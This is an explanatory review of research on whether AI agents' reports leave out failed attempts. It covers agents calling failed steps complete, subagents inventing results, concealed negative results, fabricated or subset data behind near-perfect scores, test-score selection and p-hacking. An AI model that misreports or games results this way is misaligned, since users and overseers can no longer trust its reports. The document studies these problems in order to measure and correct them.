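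Kirgis and colleagues also found that the agents acknowledged instructions early on and later ignored them, including rules on how long to explore and how long the paper could be. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit. The researchers attributed the ignored instructions to compaction, which is plausible, but they inferred this from the logs and did not compare runs with and without compaction.

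In the same experiment, the OpenClaw bug forced the detector agent's session to restart 14 times and the personality agent's 5 times, and the agents lost accumulated context with each restart. Both papers failed in much the same ways, which is weak evidence that lost context was not the main reason for the rejections. Two runs on different questions cannot rule out that it had some effect.

The agents did not hide their failures, as far as the researchers could tell from the raw model calls and all the code the agents committed. They began with more marketable claims and dropped those claims when experiments contradicted them. Nguyen praised the paper he reviewed for stating its limitations honestly. The other paper disclosed a great deal, but its reviewer, David Africa, found it so heavily hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

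Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case. The agents also gave too much weight to a lenient outside AI reviewer that recommended accepting early drafts. They cited it in their final reports, even though their own review process had never recommended acceptance. They did disclose their own verdict of "Weak Reject" when they first declared the work finished.

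The researchers repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw similar failures and another openly reported negative result. The study was small, its reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and developers have released newer models since. It shows that agents can report unwelcome results in a long research project, at least when they know that reviewers will examine the paper, but they may not do the same in an ordinary coding session that ends with three sentences to a busy user.

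### Why an agent might not mention a failure

When an agent leaves a failure out of its report, the omission alone does not reveal why. There are at least four possible explanations, and each leads to different predictions.

**Brevity.** A short report has to omit something, and failed attempts may seem less useful to the reader than the finished change. OpenAI's Codex has a setting that shortens responses, so researchers could test this explanation fairly easily by running the same tasks at several settings and counting the failures mentioned in each report. If brevity is the cause, longer reports should mention more failures. A long report that describes every small success but no failures would be evidence against it.

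Developers train models partly on scores that people or other models give to their answers. If the grader sees the report but not the log, a report that looks finished may score better than one that describes dead ends, which could teach the model to leave them out. Kirgis and colleagues did not test this hypothesis. They did check their runs for a related problem, in which an agent gets a high score with an attractive but unsupported claim, and found no significant case. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with graders who check the report against the log and one with graders who see only the report, and compare what the copies leave out.

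Kirgis and colleagues attribute forgotten instructions to lost context, which could also explain why agents leave failures out of their reports. Claude Code's subagent transcripts mark when compaction happened, so a researcher could check whether each omitted failure came before or after it. If agents omit failures just as often in sessions without compaction, compaction cannot be the main cause. Shortened output and subagents need separate checks because they can keep a failure from ever entering the main agent's context.

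**Concealment.** An agent might omit a failure that is still in its context so that the reader won't find out. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators. Four expected an agent to misreport or lie about an experiment, but the logs did not support this expectation. Evidence for concealment would include reasoning in which the agent states this aim, or more frequent omissions when the agent believes nobody can read the log. A false answer to "Did anything fail?" would be weaker evidence, since the agent might no longer have the failure in its context.

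More than one of these can occur in the same session. The model usually writes both the compaction summary and the closing report, so if it tends to describe only what worked, it could leave a failure out of the summary. The agent would then write its report with no record of the failure in its context. A researcher could detect this only by comparing the summary with the messages it replaced, while the transcript still exists.

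## How often agents' reports leave out failures and abandoned work

Nobody appears to have measured how often agents' reports leave out failed and abandoned attempts. Researchers could do this by comparing reports with logs, just as they have compared psychology papers with the original questionnaires to estimate how often measures go unreported. Existing studies of agents count related things instead, such as tool calls that a report doesn't mention, failed tasks that an agent calls complete, and developers' objections to inaccurate progress reports, and many of the figures are high.

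### Tool calls that reports do not mention

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared reports with logs in SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while using coding agents on their own projects. The collection contains 5,851 sessions, 83 percent of them in Claude Code, and 355,942 tool calls. They treated the last message of each session as the agent's report. They had a language model split each report into claims, such as "all tests pass", then matched each claim to at most one tool call in the log.

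They then calculated four scores. Omission is the share of tool calls that match no claim. To measure recoverability, they had a language model read only the report and list the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or executing. They compared this list with the log using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how much of the list is correct with how much of the log it covers.

Divergence and repair also use the agent's stated plan, and treat the plan, the log and the report as sequences of action types. Divergence measures how far the log departs from the plan, and repair measures whether the report is closer to the plan than to the log. Both use the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of items that appears in two sequences in the same order, even if other items come between them.

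| Score | Formula | Sessions | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 1 − (matched tool calls ÷ all tool calls) | 5,115 | 0.906 | 0.949 |
| Recoverability | F1 between the actions inferred from the report and those in the log | 5,289 | 0.202 | 0.143 |
| Divergence | 1 − (LCS of plan and log ÷ length of plan) | 2,646 | 0.357 | 0.333 |
| Repair | (LCS of report and plan − LCS of report and log) ÷ length of report | 2,327 | 0.105 | 0 |

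On average, a report referred to about one tool call in eleven, mostly because reports make so few claims. The median session had 59 tool calls and the median report made four claims. Four claims can match at most four calls, so a report of that length would leave out at least 1 − 4/59 of the calls in that session, or about 0.93. If three of the four claims match a call, the share left out is 0.949, the same as the median in the study. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that reports are inevitably shorter than logs.

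Length also limits the recoverability score. If the model lists four actions, all correct, its F1 against a log of 59 actions is 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or 0.13. The researchers rejected a similar formula for repair because of this limit, but they did not apply that reasoning to recoverability. They describe the average of 0.202 as a reader recovering about a fifth of the log. In a session where every listed action is correct, an F1 of 0.202 would mean that the list covers only about 11 percent of the log.

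Another problem is that the omission score compares the last message with the log of the whole session. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, counted a median of five user messages per Claude Code session in a dataset that includes 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat. Agents often report on each request as they finish it. If the shop owner had first asked the agent to repair the login page and then to speed up the orders page, every tool call from the login repair could count as omitted, even though the agent had told her about the repair at the time.

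The main problem with using omission to measure unreported failures is that it treats all tool calls alike. Suppose the log of the slow query contains 40 calls. The agent's report makes three claims, about the rewrite, the new timing and the tests, so it scores at least 1 − 3/40, or 0.925. A report that also covered the cache, its failed test, the index and the slower import would make seven claims and could score 0.825. But the agent could get an even better (lower) score by naming ten files it had read and leaving out both discarded attempts, which the owner needs to know about.

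Omission was also only slightly related to the quality of the work. The omission rate was about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written. This difference is statistically significant but far too small to help a reviewer decide which reports to distrust.

### The claim check that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also checked how many claims in the reports were false. Simple rules, such as looking for a file name in the log, settled 45 percent of the claims. A language model judged most of the rest by comparing them with the session's tool calls.

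To check the model, the researchers judged 99 of the same claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. The model had found support in the log for 66 of them, while the hand check found support for only 36. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In most of the disagreements, the model had found support for a claim and the hand check had not. In one case, an agent reported that it had pushed its changes to a remote server, but the log contained no push command.

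The researchers therefore conclude only that the share of all claims that are unsupported is probably higher than the 35.3 percent their method found. The hand check cannot give a better estimate, because the researchers drew its 99 claims only from those the rules could not settle and chose them to include every kind of verdict the model gave.

This failure undermines the omission score less. A lenient model matches too many claims to tool calls, so the score understates omission.

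### Reports that drift towards the plan

In an invented session, an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files and runs the tests, but never makes the edit. The longest common subsequence of plan and log is "read, execute", so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The agent then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both actions appear in the plan in that order, but only one appears in the log, so repair is (2 − 1) ÷ 2, or 0.5. A positive repair score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

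Reports from the real sessions did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. Repair was positive 39 percent of the time, and its median was exactly zero. But repair tended to be higher when the agent departed further from its plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55 between divergence and repair. This correlation hardly changed when the researchers controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report.

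This result suggests that an agent's report describes the process least reliably when the work did not go as planned. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich caution that the result doesn't show intent, and that it concerns the order and type of actions rather than the accuracy of outcomes.

Part of the relationship may also come from the method. The researchers classified plans and reports by their wording, but tool calls by tool name and command. Suppose an agent plans to edit a file, does so by running a script, and truthfully reports the edit. If the rules class the script as "execute" rather than "write", the session will count as showing both divergence and repair, even though the report is accurate. The study does not establish how often this happened.

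The researchers also report that agents "abandoned" 27.7 percent of their planned steps on average. These are steps the agents planned but never carried out, not attempts they discarded, and the researchers identify them only by type of action. The shop's agent planned to write a cache, check the table for an index and write an archive table, which the study would classify as "write, read, write". Because the agent's log contains many reads and writes, the session would count as having no abandoned steps, even though the agent discarded two attempts and never started on the archive table.

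### Failed steps that agents call complete

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, started from work they knew had failed. They gave nine models 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 large steps on the same code. In one task, the agent builds an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then updates it for successive versions of the language. After each step, a grading program hidden from the agent marked the step as passed or failed.

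The researchers sampled 2,157 steps, both passed and failed, and had Claude Opus 5.5 label how the agent's final report described each one. They did not show it which model had written the report or whether the step had passed. In 52 percent of failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete and named no shortcoming. In another 26 percent it named a specific failing check or missing feature, and in 3 percent it said it had stopped because of the time limit. The remaining 19 percent ended without a final report.

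Across all models, 65 percent of steps failed. Among steps that the agent reported as complete without naming a gap, 57 percent failed, so such a report was weak evidence of success. The models differed a great deal, though.

| Model | Steps that failed | Steps that failed despite a report of completion with no gaps | Failed steps in which the agent named a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% | 68% |
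| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% | 52% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% | at most 37% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% | 26% |

When Claude Opus 5.5 gives a report without gaps, the chance that the step failed is 26 percent, compared with 43 percent overall. For Grok 4.7, the chance is 82 percent, compared with 86 percent overall, so its users learn less from such a report.

These agents may not have known they had failed. In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 built a web page layout engine that passed every public test but gave some elements the wrong size. Two public tests covered that kind of layout, compared with 22 hidden tests, whose results the agent could not have reported because it never saw them.

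Performance tasks raise a similar problem. To pass a performance step, the agent had to make the code faster than a reference solution without changing its output. In 88 percent of the failed performance steps, the code produced correct output but was too slow. An agent that had made the code three times as fast might reasonably call its work complete if it didn't know that the grading program required a fourfold speedup.

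In other cases, the agent did see signs of trouble. A DeepSeek model got an invalid number where the documentation called for 0, accepted it because the older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Claude Fable 5.1 dismissed its own type checker's warnings about 11 methods. Zeng and colleagues describe many such cases but do not say how many of the 52 percent involved a failure visible in the agent's own session, which would be much closer to a rate of unreported failures.

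*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research by AI agents, describes another study with a similar result. In that study, 641 of 849 failed runs in Claude Code (75.5 percent) ended with a message saying that the work was complete. The runs used ten models from different developers, so the problem is not specific to one company's models. But this study, like the previous one, counts a run as failed only if its final result was wrong.

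Neither study examines the attempts that came before the final result. If an agent tries five approaches and the fifth passes, the step counts as a success, and a report that leaves out the other four counts as accurate. The shop's agent would do well on this kind of test because its final query works.

### Negative results in agents' research papers

The closest count comes from Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They turned published scientific papers into 100 research tasks and ran each task with eight combinations of model and harness, for a total of 800 runs. An AI judge then checked each run's logs, code, data and final report for 45 kinds of failure, and had to cite evidence for every finding, such as a line in a log.

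One of the 45 failures is "exaggerating findings while concealing negative results or failed iterations". The judge found it in 625 of the 800 runs (78.1 percent), and it was among the ten most common failures for every model. "Failed iterations" is close to what this reference calls failed runs, so the figure is good evidence that agents' research reports often omit them or play them down.

The category combines exaggeration with concealment, so the figure does not measure how often agents' reports leave out failures or abandoned work. A report could qualify mainly because its conclusion was too strong. The figure also counts runs rather than attempts, so a run with one hidden failure counts the same as a run with twenty. Fei and colleagues checked the judge against human experts on 50 runs and found fairly good agreement (kappa 0.75) across all 45 categories combined. They did not report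 agreement for each category, so the judge may be more or less reliable on this one.

Even more often, in 82.5 percent of runs, the agent found a serious flaw while reviewing its own work and delivered the work without fixing it. In one run, the agent compared a simple method for forecasting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems with a neural network. The agent reported at the start of the abstract that the simple method's error was 22.4 percent lower. But the network had learned so little that its forecasts were hardly better than always predicting the average. The agent recognised this in its review section and called the headline finding "uninterpretable", yet didn't change the abstract.

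Someone who checked only whether a report mentions a failure would count this one as disclosed, but most readers of the abstract would still be misled. A useful measurement therefore has to include where a report mentions a failure and whether its main claim accounts for it.

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-up papers in 15 directions proposed by scientists, mostly from US national laboratories. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed an integrity check by an AI judge. The most frequent problems mostly involved false reporting rather than selective reporting: papers that did not match their code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and false claims of completed work (68).

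The researchers also inspected 64 of the runs by hand to see why the agents fell short, and identified three habits.

| Habit | Runs | Relation to unreported attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting weak checks of its own work | 58 | The agent may not know that anything failed |
| Documenting an unmet requirement, or settling for a poorer solution, instead of fixing it | 34 | The agent may have reported the failure openly |
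| Replacing required work with less or easier work | 21 | The missing work may never have begun |

In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings, but the program it used to launch the experiments included only one setting. It checked its progress against the same incomplete list, so all 41 runs appeared finished even though it had never tried the four experiments at the other setting. By contrast, an agent that admits it missed its target has reported what a reader would want to know. How often agents show any of these three habits doesn't measure how many attempts they hide.

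In 128 of the 135 submissions, the required files or records were inadequate. The requirements included a plan written before the evaluation, training logs and a record of attempted work. Lee and colleagues group these together, so it is unclear how many agents failed to record their attempts. Still, the result suggests that instructions to keep records are not enough by themselves.

The integrity results also depend on the judge. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, regraded 30 of the submissions with a different model and harness, and twice as many passed. They also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. This error is easier to make when an agent has produced many similar results. A reader who finds the number in the files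 could wrongly conclude that it is correct.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a clearer example of selective reporting from InnovationEval, a 2026 case study by Owen. The agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. Their transcripts show that they were aware of this selection, but they disclosed it only in passing or not at all. Lost context would not easily explain the omission. The case study does not measure how often agents report selectively.

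In the two research projects by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents reported their negative results openly, which shows that agents don't always omit them. But two projects are too few to estimate how often agents leave such results out.

### What developers notice

Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to its actions, and found 16,118. They classified 22.6 percent of these as inaccurate self-reporting, which mostly means that the agent claimed success too early. For example, an agent says that an upload succeeded, and the developer replies that it did not.

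This percentage is a share of the episodes, not of all reports. It corresponds to about 3,600 episodes. One session can contain several of these, so at most 18 percent of the sessions contained one that the researchers detected. The true number of inaccurate reports is probably higher, because some developers fix a problem without mentioning it in the chat and others never notice it.

Omissions are especially hard to find through user complaints. A developer who opens a page and sees an error knows at once that the agent's claim "the page now works" is false. But a shop owner whose page works has no reason to complain if the agent leaves discarded attempts out of its report, so the session would look like a success. An agent that concealed its discarded attempts perfectly would produce no episodes at all. The study therefore provides little evidence about selective reporting, although it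 is strong evidence that premature claims of success cause trouble in practice.

Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of all episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of episodes per user message fell over the same period, so the larger share does not mean that agents' reports were getting worse. The growth may also partly reflect an increase in command-line sessions towards the end of the period, since inaccurate self-reporting was more common in those sessions than in code editors. Within each type of session, the upward trend was not statistically significant.

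The researchers could not determine the cause of nearly half of these episodes from the conversation, so the study provides little evidence about whether the cause was brevity, lost context or concealment.

### The measurement that is missing

No study appears to have counted how many discarded approaches or reverted edits are missing from agents' reports, though there are probably many. Tang and colleagues report that the SWE-chat researchers found that only 44 percent of the code agents wrote survived into the final commits. Developers rejected or rewrote some of the rest, so the agents did not discard all of it themselves. The figure also doesn't show how much of the discarded work the agents mentioned.

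Researchers could measure the rate by starting with the attempts in the log and checking whether the report mentions them. They would need sessions with complete logs, including those of subagents, and all the messages the agent sent to the user about each request. Two people would independently divide each log into attempts and note how each one turned out and whether the agent kept it. They would have to agree on how to treat small errors, because readers don't want to read about mistyped commands.

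Software could help find reverted edits by replaying the recorded changes to each file and listing everything that was added but is missing from the final version. This would find the shop's cache code and migration file without anyone reading the whole log. Like Claude Code's file snapshots, it could miss database changes and edits made through shell commands. People would also still have to group the edits into attempts.

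The researchers could next check whether the reports mention each attempt and give its outcome, then calculate the share of discarded attempts that the reports leave out.

That number would need a comparison, because short reports leave out successes too. The obvious one is the share of kept attempts that are missing:

selection gap = share of discarded attempts missing − share of kept attempts missing

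If agents left out 60 percent of discarded attempts and 60 percent of kept ones, the reports would be short but would not favor what worked. If they left out 90 percent of discarded attempts and 10 percent of kept ones, the gap between the two rates would be 80 percentage points. For the slow query, the agent left out both discarded attempts and reported the one it kept, so the gap is 100 points, but a single session proves very little.

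Even a well-meaning agent can be expected to leave some attempts out of its report, because users mainly want to know what has changed in their files. Researchers should therefore show users the missing attempts and ask whether knowing about them would have led to a different decision. They could also sort the attempts by outcome, since an agent sometimes abandons an approach that worked. Recording whether each attempt was still in the agent's context when it wrote the report would help separate selective reporting from forgetting.

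SWE-chat would be a reasonable place to start, because it contains tool calls, agents' messages and 14,459 commits from real projects. Until someone does this work, the following figures are the closest available.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Sample | Figure | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Tool calls that no claim in the last message matches | 5,115 sessions | 90.6% on average | Whether the missing calls belonged to failed or abandoned attempts |
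| Zeng and colleagues | Failed steps that the agent called complete without naming a gap | Failed steps among 2,157 sampled | 52% | Whether the agent knew of the failure, or what it tried before |
| Fei and colleagues | Runs with exaggerated findings and concealed negative results or failed iterations | 800 runs | 78.1% | How many attempts are missing, or how much of the figure is exaggeration |
| Lee and colleagues | Runs in which the agent accepted weak checks of its own work | 64 runs | 58 runs | Whether the paper left out any attempts |
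| Tang and colleagues | Developers' objections that concerned inaccurate self-reports | 16,118 episodes | 22.6% | Omissions that developers did not notice or mention |

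## How unreported attempts inflate the result that is reported

If results vary by chance and an agent reports only the best one, the reported result will on average be better than the true value. We can calculate how much a given number of missing attempts could inflate the result, but nobody knows how many attempts are missing from agents' reports.

Both conditions matter. Leaving out a run that crashed because the machine ran out of memory does not bias the remaining results. The shop's agent left out two attempts, which deprived the owner of a choice, but its figure of 0.5 seconds was still a fair measurement of the rewritten query, because a drop from 2 seconds is far larger than the usual variation between timings. Inflation is a problem mainly in research and testing, where the differences between attempts are often small enough to be due to chance.

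### The best of many tries

Researchers who want to know whether a treatment has an effect usually report a p-value. This is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the treatment did nothing. Many fields call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. A test of a useless treatment therefore has a 5 percent chance of a false positive and a 95 percent chance of correctly finding nothing. If an agent runs N independent tests of useless treatments:

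chance of at least one significant result = 1 − 0.95^N

If an agent runs 20 independent tests at the 5 percent significance level and there is no real effect, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. If the agent reports only the significant test, its report will look the same as one from an agent that ran a single test.

Accuracy scores behave similarly. Suppose an agent builds 20 versions of a program that sorts emails, each right 80 percent of the time in the long run, and tries each one on 1,000 emails. The standard deviation of each score, or how much it typically varies by luck, is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version should score about 80 + 1.87 × 1.26, or 82.4 percent, on average. On new emails, the same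 version would be right about 80 percent of the time.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected best score if true accuracy is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 23% | 81.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 82.4% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 83.2% |

The last column assumes that chance affects each version's score independently. In practice, an agent would usually try all 20 versions on the same 1,000 emails, and similar versions tend to make mistakes on the same ones. If the emails happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, which doesn't add to the gain from choosing the highest. When the correlation between any two scores is r, the expected gain from choosing the best is multiplied by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.75 would halve the gain, to about 1.2 points. If all the versions gave identical answers, there would be no gain.

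A reader who knew the number of attempts could correct for much of this. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest method for p-values, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a p-value would have to be at most 0.0025 instead of 0.05. Even if nothing has an effect, the smallest of 20 independent p-values will be 0.03 or lower 46 percent of the time, so a p-value of 0.03 that is fairly convincing from a single test is weak evidence as the best of 20. For the email program, the reader would know that a score of 82.4 percent is no evidence that the winning version is better than 80 percent. She would learn even more from all 20 scores, because a spread much wider than luck would produce suggests that some versions really are better.

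In *Show Your Work* (2019), Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed that machine learning researchers report the best validation score they would expect as a function of the number of trials they ran, so that readers could compare methods at the same number of trials. Otherwise, a new method with 100 trials could beat an old one with 5 because of the extra trials alone.

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary software. If a faulty program passes an unreliable test 30 percent of the time, an agent that runs the test up to five times has an 83 percent chance of seeing at least one pass. If the first four runs fail and the fifth passes, reporting only that "the test passes" would be misleading.

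### Comparisons that nobody ran

Even an accurate count of attempts may not be enough. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives the example of an agent that studies how a minimum wage affects employment and could look at either teenagers or adults. Suppose the wage affects neither group. The agent looks over the data, notices a larger change among teenagers, and runs one test, on teenagers. A complete list of its tests would have only one entry.

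But if the data had looked different, the agent would have tested adults. If it always picks the group with the stronger apparent effect, and the two groups are independent, its chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent, nearly double the nominal 5 percent, even though it ran only one test.

Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described this problem among human researchers in *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), and statisticians often call it the garden of forking paths. A researcher can be honest, make only one attempt, and still end up with a p-value that is too low by making a series of sensible choices, each suggested by the data.

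Agents seem to work this way routinely. Gunsilius and colleagues examined thousands of runs in which an agent analysed an economic dataset. In 94 percent of them, the agent inspected the data in the first tenth of its work, and in 98 percent it ran some analysis before writing a script. The prompt partly encouraged this, but most people would do the same with an unfamiliar dataset.

### Choosing a winner by its test score

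Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit a model to the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions, and keep the test data for a final measurement. The test score is a fair estimate only if the researchers did not use it to choose a version.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, checked whether two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, follow this rule. Both systems plan experiments, run them and write papers. Each uses a reward function to evaluate its own attempts and decide which to take further. In both systems, the reward function has access to the test scores.

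The researchers collected 20 projects and picked five candidates from each project's records, so that ranking the candidates by training and validation results gave the same order as ranking them by test score. They then made a copy in which they reversed only the test scores, giving the best candidate the worst score and the worst candidate the best. A reward function that ignored test scores would choose the same way from both sets. The researchers ran each set ten times, which gave 200 trials per condition for each system.

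| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Only the test scores differed, so they must have caused the change. The effect was much larger in The AI Scientist v2, which chose the worst candidate in about half of the trials when that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory still chose the best candidate more often than any other.

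The reversed sets are somewhat artificial. Avoiding a model with the best validation results and the worst test score could be prudent, since it might have a bug. But that hardly explains why The AI Scientist v2 so often preferred the candidate with the worst training and validation results.

The experiment also does not show how much this kind of selection inflates a published score. Chance alone would probably add very little here, because the test set had 10,000 items. Picking the best of five equally good candidates with a true accuracy of 80 percent would raise the score by less than half a percentage point on average. The gain would be larger with a smaller test set or hundreds of candidates.

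Another experiment in the study found much larger distortions. The researchers secretly gave 20 or 30 percent of the test items the wrong label, so no honest method could be expected to score much above 80 or 70 percent. The AI Scientist v2 still reported scores between 97 and 100 percent in four of its 20 runs. It had used only part of the data it received or had made up new data, and its papers sometimes did not disclose this. Agent Laboratory evaluated its method on a subset in one run and on invented data in another, and neither paper mentioned it. When a paper left out such a change to the data, even a reader who knew exactly how many models the system had tried would have been badly misled.

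Luo and colleagues found that only some choices favoured a good result. When they offered two equally valid measures of accuracy, neither system seemed to pick the more flattering one. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the measures, and it tended to pick the first few datasets on a list. The AI Scientist v2 leaned towards easy datasets when the prompt gave the best previous score on each one. The easiest group made up 47 percent of its choices with those scores, compared with 18 percent without them.

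These systems are old by now, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current agents do. The researchers had to replace one of The AI Scientist v2's default models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it was already deprecated in August 2025. But any system can make this mistake, whatever model it uses, if the component that picks the winner has access to the test scores. Developers could prevent it by withholding those scores until the system has made its choice.

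### Significant findings in data with no effects

Gunsilius and colleagues tested much newer agents. They simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of a programme to help people find work. Each dataset had 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to the programme, and nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, measured after 6 and 12 months. They generated the data so that the programme had no effect on any outcome.

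They asked each agent for a "compelling, defensible finding" that would motivate a team's next study. They let it explore the data freely and told it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. The table shows how often each agent reported a significant result.

| Model | Reported a significant effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
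| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

If the 18 outcome measurements were independent, testing each one once would produce at least one false positive 60 percent of the time. The outcomes are related, so the actual rate would be somewhat lower. Reaching 98 percent would take about 77 independent tests. The agents could easily run that many, since they could also choose which participants to include and what to control for. When GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models led with a significant result, they typically reported running more than 300 tests.

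GPT-6-Luna did much the same with real data. The researchers took three published economics studies and either shuffled the treatment among the participants or added an imaginary one, so there was again no real effect to find. The agent reported a significant effect in 97 percent of 102 datasets.

The request clearly encouraged the agent to search for a compelling finding, so these figures don't show how often agents produce false findings in general. The user also might not mind such a search if the result is only an idea for the next study. Still, the figures show that a fairly ordinary request can make a p-value almost meaningless, even if the agent calculates it correctly.

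### Correcting a p-value by replaying the agent

Unlike a human analyst, an agent can start again with no memory of its first analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how strongly its choice depended on the results. They call their measure the selection multiplier:

selection multiplier = chance of choosing the analysis when its p-value is at least as low as the reported one ÷ overall chance of choosing it

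corrected p-value = reported p-value × selection multiplier

In the minimum wage example, the agent chooses teenagers half of the time overall. But when the p-value for teenagers is 0.05 or less, it chooses them 97.5 percent of the time, because the p-value for adults is rarely lower. The multiplier is 0.975 ÷ 0.5, or 1.95, so a reported p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.0975, which matches the false positive rate calculated earlier. If the agent's choice did not depend on the data, the multiplier would be 1 and the p-value would need no correction.

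Nobody knows these probabilities for a real agent, so the method estimates them in six steps:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports a p-value, along with the code for its analysis.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data, such as 200 of the 2,000 participants, and runs that code on each one. This is quick because it does not involve the agent.
3. She sorts the subsamples into a favourable group, where the p-value is at or below the reported one, and a group with all the others.
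4. She runs a fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt, on a number of subsamples from each group.
5. Each copy first commits to its own analysis. It then sees a description of the original analysis and judges whether the two are statistically the same.
6. She compares how often the copies chose the original analysis in the two groups and calculates the corrected p-value.

The researchers tried this on data from a 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger, who surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. The researchers asked GPT-6-Luna for the "most statistically compelling finding" it could justify. The agent reported that the minimum wage increase had raised employment by about three workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.0252.

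They then replayed the agent on 3,000 subsamples of 150 restaurants. It chose the same analysis in 12.6 percent of the favourable subsamples and 7.2 percent of the others, which gives:

corrected p-value = (0.0252 × 0.126) ÷ (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.072) = 0.043

The multiplier is therefore about 1.7. The corrected value is still below 0.05, but the number of replays was limited, and the upper confidence bound is 0.052. The finding is no longer significant on the researchers' stricter test, which uses that bound.

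With enough replays, the replay method reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positives from 98 percent to 5.1 percent in the simulated trials, and from 97 percent to 5.9 percent in the three real studies. However, it missed more true effects than a test chosen in advance. When the researchers made the programme raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, the replay method detected the effect 49 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the test chosen in advance. With a larger effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 88 and 99 percent. A researcher who already knows what she wants to test is better off specifying the test before the agent sees the data.

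### Why agents' own corrections fall short

Some agents correct for the many tests they have run, even when no one asks them to. In the simulated trials, GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models applied a correction to nearly all of their significant findings, and GPT-6-Luna applied one to 58 percent. This is better than reporting no correction, because a reader who reaches it learns that the agent ran many tests.

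Many readers might not get that far. None of the agents gave the corrected p-value as its single headline result. Depending on the model, the opening of the report gave the corrected value for only 7 to 25 percent of the significant findings, and 31 to 85 percent of the openings gave no concrete reason to doubt the finding. The forecasting paper that called its own headline result "uninterpretable" had the same weakness.

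The corrections are also unreliable, because their size depends on how many tests the agent happened to run. With the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and used Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. This raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. But in replays on subsamples, the number of tests it counted ranged from 6 to 194, and in 200 runs on the full data with the treatment shuffled, it ranged from 12 to 1,252.

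A valid correction of this kind has to cover every analysis the agent might have reported, including those it would have run only if the data had looked different. In between 25 and 36 percent of the replays, the agent settled on an analysis that was not among the original 26. It reported 129 different analyses across all the replays, and correcting for only 38 would raise the p-value to 1. Gunsilius and colleagues conclude that the agent's list omitted too many analyses for a valid correction, though correcting for the listed ones was enough to eliminate the finding. Their own method gave a p-value of 0.053.

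A correction for 26 tests limits the risk of any false positive among them, whichever one the agent reports. The replay method instead estimates how far the agent's preference for good results distorted the reported p-value. If the agent would usually have chosen the same analysis anyway, the replay correction can be much smaller.

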